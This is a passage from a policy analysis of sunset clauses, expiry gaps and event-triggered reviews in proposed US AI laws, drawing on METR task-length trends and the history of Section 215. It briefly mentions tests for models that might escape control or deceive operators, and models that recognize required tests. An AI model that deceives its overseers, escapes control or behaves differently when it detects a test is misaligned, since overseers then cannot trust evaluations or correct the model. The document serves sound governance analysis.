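A model that starts with tasks of 27 hours would reach tasks of 270 hours in a year, or nearly seven working weeks. In two years it would reach 2,700 hours, more than a year's work for one person. The models on sale when the rules came out might handle tasks three times as long as the models in the test results that the Under Secretary's staff collected on the first day. The U.S. House bill also delays any change to the thresholds until at least 180 days after publication. Because the Under Secretary can only raise the thresholds, this delay mostly affects companies waiting for relief.

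Task length is not a measure of risk. In under a minute, a model could give someone the one missing step in making a pathogen, while a month of bookkeeping might endanger nobody. Equal multiples of task length also don't represent equal gains in ability. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, analyzed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that difficulty for AI hardly rises between tasks of two minutes and tasks of thirty, so going from three minutes to thirty was much easier than the next tenfold increase, from thirty minutes to five hours.

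The trend may also change, and METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that the tasks behind it are self-contained and well specified, whereas most real work depends on earlier conversations and familiarity with a project. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues that AI's time horizon on real work is much shorter and growing much more slowly. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) gives this some support. In October, the company's agents completed an estimated 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. That is far short of a 50% success rate on 27-hour tasks, though doubling the success rate in seven months is still fast.

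The 3.6-month figure seems fairly reliable as a description of METR's tests. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, reran the analysis allowing for more uncertainty about how long people take to do the tasks. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version, but a consistent error in the human times could make the task lengths wrong by a factor of 2.3.

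If doubling took a full year instead, task length would grow only 9% during a 45-day order and fourfold between two-year reviews. Short emergency orders therefore look sensible at either speed, but the forecast matters for longer intervals. Two years is too long to leave a technical rule unreviewed if METR's trend is even roughly right. Extending that trend over the seven years of the Hawley-Blumenthal program gives a ten-million-fold increase, which is useless as a forecast.

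### What happened to earlier sunsets

Surveillance law shows how much a renewal depends on what lawmakers know. The Patriot Act of 2001 put an expiry date on Section 215, which let the government demand business records. Congress extended the section several times between 2006 and 2011. During those years the government was using it to collect Americans' phone records in bulk, without the knowledge of the public or many members of Congress. Edward Snowden, a former intelligence contractor, exposed the program in 2013. A federal oversight board then reported that it had found no case involving a threat to the United States in which the program made a concrete difference to a counterterrorism investigation.

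When Section 215 came up for renewal in 2015, Congress let it lapse briefly and then renewed it with a ban on bulk collection. In 2020, Congress let it expire. Lawmakers had faced the same kind of deadline in 2011, but by 2015 they knew how the government was using the power. An AI law with a sunset clause but no information rights would probably be renewed the way Section 215 was in 2011.

Even lawmakers who know how well a temporary law has worked may decide whether to renew it on other grounds. Oh (2015), in *The Pivotal Politics of Temporary Legislation*, argues that renewal depends on the permanent policy that would return if the temporary one ended, and on whether key legislators can accept it. If a federal testing program expired, there would be no program. A senator who prefers that outcome can block renewal even if the tests have been useful, while a senator who fears it may vote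 to renew a bad program.

American states have tried sunsets on a larger scale. Colorado passed the first general sunset law in 1976, and dozens of states followed, usually by setting expiry dates for agencies and reviewing them beforehand. The Mercatus Center's *Sunset Legislation in the States* describes these reviews as a bargaining tool, because a legislature has more influence over an agency it can allow to expire. This tool would be less effective for CAISI. H.R. 9363 would end the center's legal basis after five years, which is little threat to an administration that already wants to sideline it.

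*The Economic Effects of Sunset Laws*, by Quandt, summarizes a 2025 statistical study by Jones and Quandt that found the most consistent economic gains from sunsets on agencies. Sunsets on individual rules helped only if legislators reviewed the rules closely and let them lapse by default. Otherwise the expiration dates became symbolic. The study doesn't show that sunsets improve safety rules, because it measured only economic effects, but its finding about symbolic dates fits the early renewals of Section 215.

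Kysar (2011) is more skeptical. *Lasting Legislation*, which is largely about the budget, denies that sunsets tend to give lawmakers better information or more flexibility, partly because lawmakers can't tell in advance how long a law should last. The doubling-time example has the same weakness. It can show that two years is probably too long for some rules, but not whether a legislature should choose six months or twelve.

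A sunset or review date seems to produce a real re-examination when somebody has collected evidence beforehand and legislators are willing to let the law end. In a foreword to Molloy and colleagues' report, the British constitutional scholar Lord Norton similarly recommends that a renewable sunset clause come with a process for reviewing whether the law has worked.

### The Hawley-Blumenthal testing program

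The U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*, whose information powers Kwon and Casper criticized, comes close to this. The bill, sponsored by Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, would use a temporary program to work out what permanent oversight should look like.

The Energy Department would have 90 days to set up a program that tests models trained with more than 10^26 operations. The program would look for signs that a model might escape control, deceive its operators, help a foreign adversary or threaten critical infrastructure. Developers would have to take part and could not deploy a covered model otherwise. Violations would carry fines of at least $1 million a day. The bill doesn't require models to pass the tests, so a developer that cooperated fully could release a model with terrible test results.

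Within 360 days of the bill becoming law, the Secretary of Energy would send Congress a plan for permanent oversight, based on the test results. It would recommend standards, licensing requirements and perhaps a new agency. The program might have only nine months of evidence by then, but the Secretary would have to update the plan at least once a year.

The Hawley-Blumenthal bill is a good response to shared uncertainty because it makes the government gather evidence before Congress has to choose a permanent system. The MIRI Technical Governance Team's *The Hawley-Blumenthal AI Risk Evaluation Act* (2025) welcomes the bill as a foundation for governance that would help officials keep up with AI. But Congress could ignore every plan, and the bill provides no money for the testing.

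The expiry clause also has a gap. The program would end after seven years unless Congress renewed it, but the duty to take part and the ban on deployment have no end date. If the program closed, developers would argue that they had nothing left to take part in and could release any model. Opponents could reply that every release was illegal because compliance had become impossible. A court would probably side with the developers, since Congress is unlikely to have meant to ban frontier models by letting a testing program expire.

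Congress could settle this with one extra sentence, either ending the duties along with the program or requiring developers to keep handing over documents until a permanent system replaces the program. The second option would give companies less to gain from delay.

The bill makes its threshold harder to change. The Secretary could propose a new definition of the models the bill covers, but Congress would have to approve it by joint resolution. If Congress did nothing, an outdated definition would stay in force, even if the Energy Department's tests showed that smaller models had become dangerous.

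Legisletter's *S. 2938* showed no action on the bill since the day it was introduced and referred to the Senate Commerce Committee. Like the FRONTIER Act, the bill will lapse in early January unless Congress passes it.

### Three years without state laws

The discussion draft of the Great American AI Act would have preempted state and local laws that specifically target the development of AI models, with a sunset three years after enactment, according to the Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte's *Section-by-Section Summary, Great American Artificial Intelligence Act (Discussion Draft)*. States could still have regulated how people use AI, and general laws would have continued to apply. Saxena notes that Congress could have renewed the preemption.

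In Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026), Brad Carson, president of Americans for Responsible Innovation, called preemption a "generational mistake" because it would have stopped states from responding to new harms in a fast-moving field. Route Fifty's *Worries mount about another state AI law preemption* (2026) reports similar fears among state lawmakers.

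The time limit answers part of this objection. After three years, companies that wanted to keep one national rule would have had to persuade Congress to renew it, and Congress could have asked them for evidence in return. The FRONTIER Act's ban on state rules has no end date, so states and their allies would have to persuade Congress to pass a new law to remove it.

Three years is still a long time to suspend state regulation. In 1932, Justice Louis Brandeis wrote that a state could serve as a laboratory and try out policies without risk to the rest of the country. If New York couldn't enforce the RAISE Act, Congress would reach 2029 or 2030 without knowing whether DIGIT's quarterly summaries had been useful. It would have evidence about the federal system but little to compare it with. Once the preemption expired, state laws would generally become enforceable again, but the officials who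 knew how to apply them might have found other jobs.

The summary also describes no review of whether preemption had worked. The draft does require a Government Accountability Office report, but on federal rules that hold back AI innovation. It authorized funding for CAISI only from 2027 to 2029, so that authorization could have run out at about the same time as the ban on state laws. Congress could have kept funding CAISI without a new authorization, but lawmakers would have faced decisions about the funding and the ban together.

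A better version would let states keep collecting incident reports during the three years and require an independent comparison of state and federal results six months before the deadline. Companies would lose some uniformity, but Congress would have much better evidence for deciding whether to renew.

### When expiry does harm

A law can expire when people need it. The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015, which lets companies share information about cyberthreats without antitrust liability, lapsed for about six weeks in the fall of 2025 during a government shutdown. Congress then revived it temporarily, but Roll Call reported in June 2026 that political objections to the government's cybersecurity agency were helping to hold up a long-term renewal. Based on Oh's argument, we would expect something like this, since the objections were not to information sharing itself.

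A major AI model could be released during a six-week gap in the law. Congress could reduce this danger by giving an expiring safety law one automatic 90-day extension if neither chamber has voted on renewal. It could also make simple, cheap duties permanent, such as reporting incidents and stolen weights, and put sunsets only on rules that rest on weak science, such as required tests.

Repeated renewals also attract lobbying. Kysar argues that temporary laws let lawmakers extract more from interest groups and make it harder for companies and governments to plan. AI developers can afford lobbyists for every renewal, while a small nonprofit may manage only one campaign. But permanent laws attract lobbying too, and a deadline can sometimes push an industry to disclose information. Gersen's case study is the Terrorism Risk Insurance Act of 2002, a temporary federal backstop for insurers. An industry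 that wants such a law extended has a reason to show lawmakers data it would otherwise withhold. AI companies have this reason when preemption is about to expire, but they can wait for a burdensome safety rule to expire without disclosing anything.

An engineer choosing between a lab and CAISI might also hesitate to join a center whose legal basis ends in five years. In Britain, though, AISI hired more than 100 technical staff without any law guaranteeing its future, so interesting work and access to models may matter more than a permanent legal basis. A legislature can avoid most of the problem by applying the sunset clause to the rules and making the office permanent.

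This would also protect what the staff have learned. If an office closes, its test code may survive, but nobody will remember why an earlier version of a test failed. Ginsburg, Masur and McAdams (2014) list two further drawbacks of temporary law. People may have to adapt twice, when the law starts and when it ends, and legislators may write it less carefully. If a rule lasts only two years, for example, a developer might build the cheapest monitoring system that complies.

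Underhill and Ayres (2022) cite earlier work finding that bills with sunset clauses are more likely to pass. In a divided Congress, the realistic choice may be between a temporary AI law and none.

### Reviews triggered by events

A review on a fixed date can come before regulators have learned anything or too late to matter. Lawmakers can instead tie the review to a trigger, such as a serious incident or evidence that models recognize a required test. They can also set a trigger for when a rule takes effect. In *Innovation Experimentalism in the Age of the Sharing Economy*, Ranchordás (2015) discusses "sunrise" clauses, which delay a rule until more information is available or a technology is in wide commercial use.

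An event trigger works only if someone outside the company can find out that the event has happened. A sunrise clause might, for example, require continuous monitoring of internal AI research once AI had doubled a developer's pace of progress. Anthropic's policy has a similar threshold, which the company said in November it had met. But METR had already found that Anthropic's August report understated the acceleration, so a law that relied on the company's judgment might have taken effect too late.

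Incident reports are the obvious source of information for a review. In Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*, Daniel Ho of Stanford argues that the government needs reports when things go wrong, in addition to testing before release. The Hawley-Blumenthal bill has no standing system for such reports, so the Energy Department could miss a failure that appears only after a model's release.

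People can also argue over how a trigger is defined, and a test may lose its usefulness too gradually to set one off. A fixed review date is therefore still useful as a backstop. An office might have to review a required test within 30 days if two developers report that their models usually recognize it, and after 12 months in any case. It would then have to publish its reasons for keeping, changing or dropping the test. If it published nothing, the requirement would lapse, but developers would still have to report what tests they ran and what they found.

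The FRONTIER Act already uses event triggers for companies. For example, the Under Secretary can order an extra assessment after a serious incident. But no incident would require the Under Secretary to review the office's own rules, even if the developer turned out to have followed them exactly.
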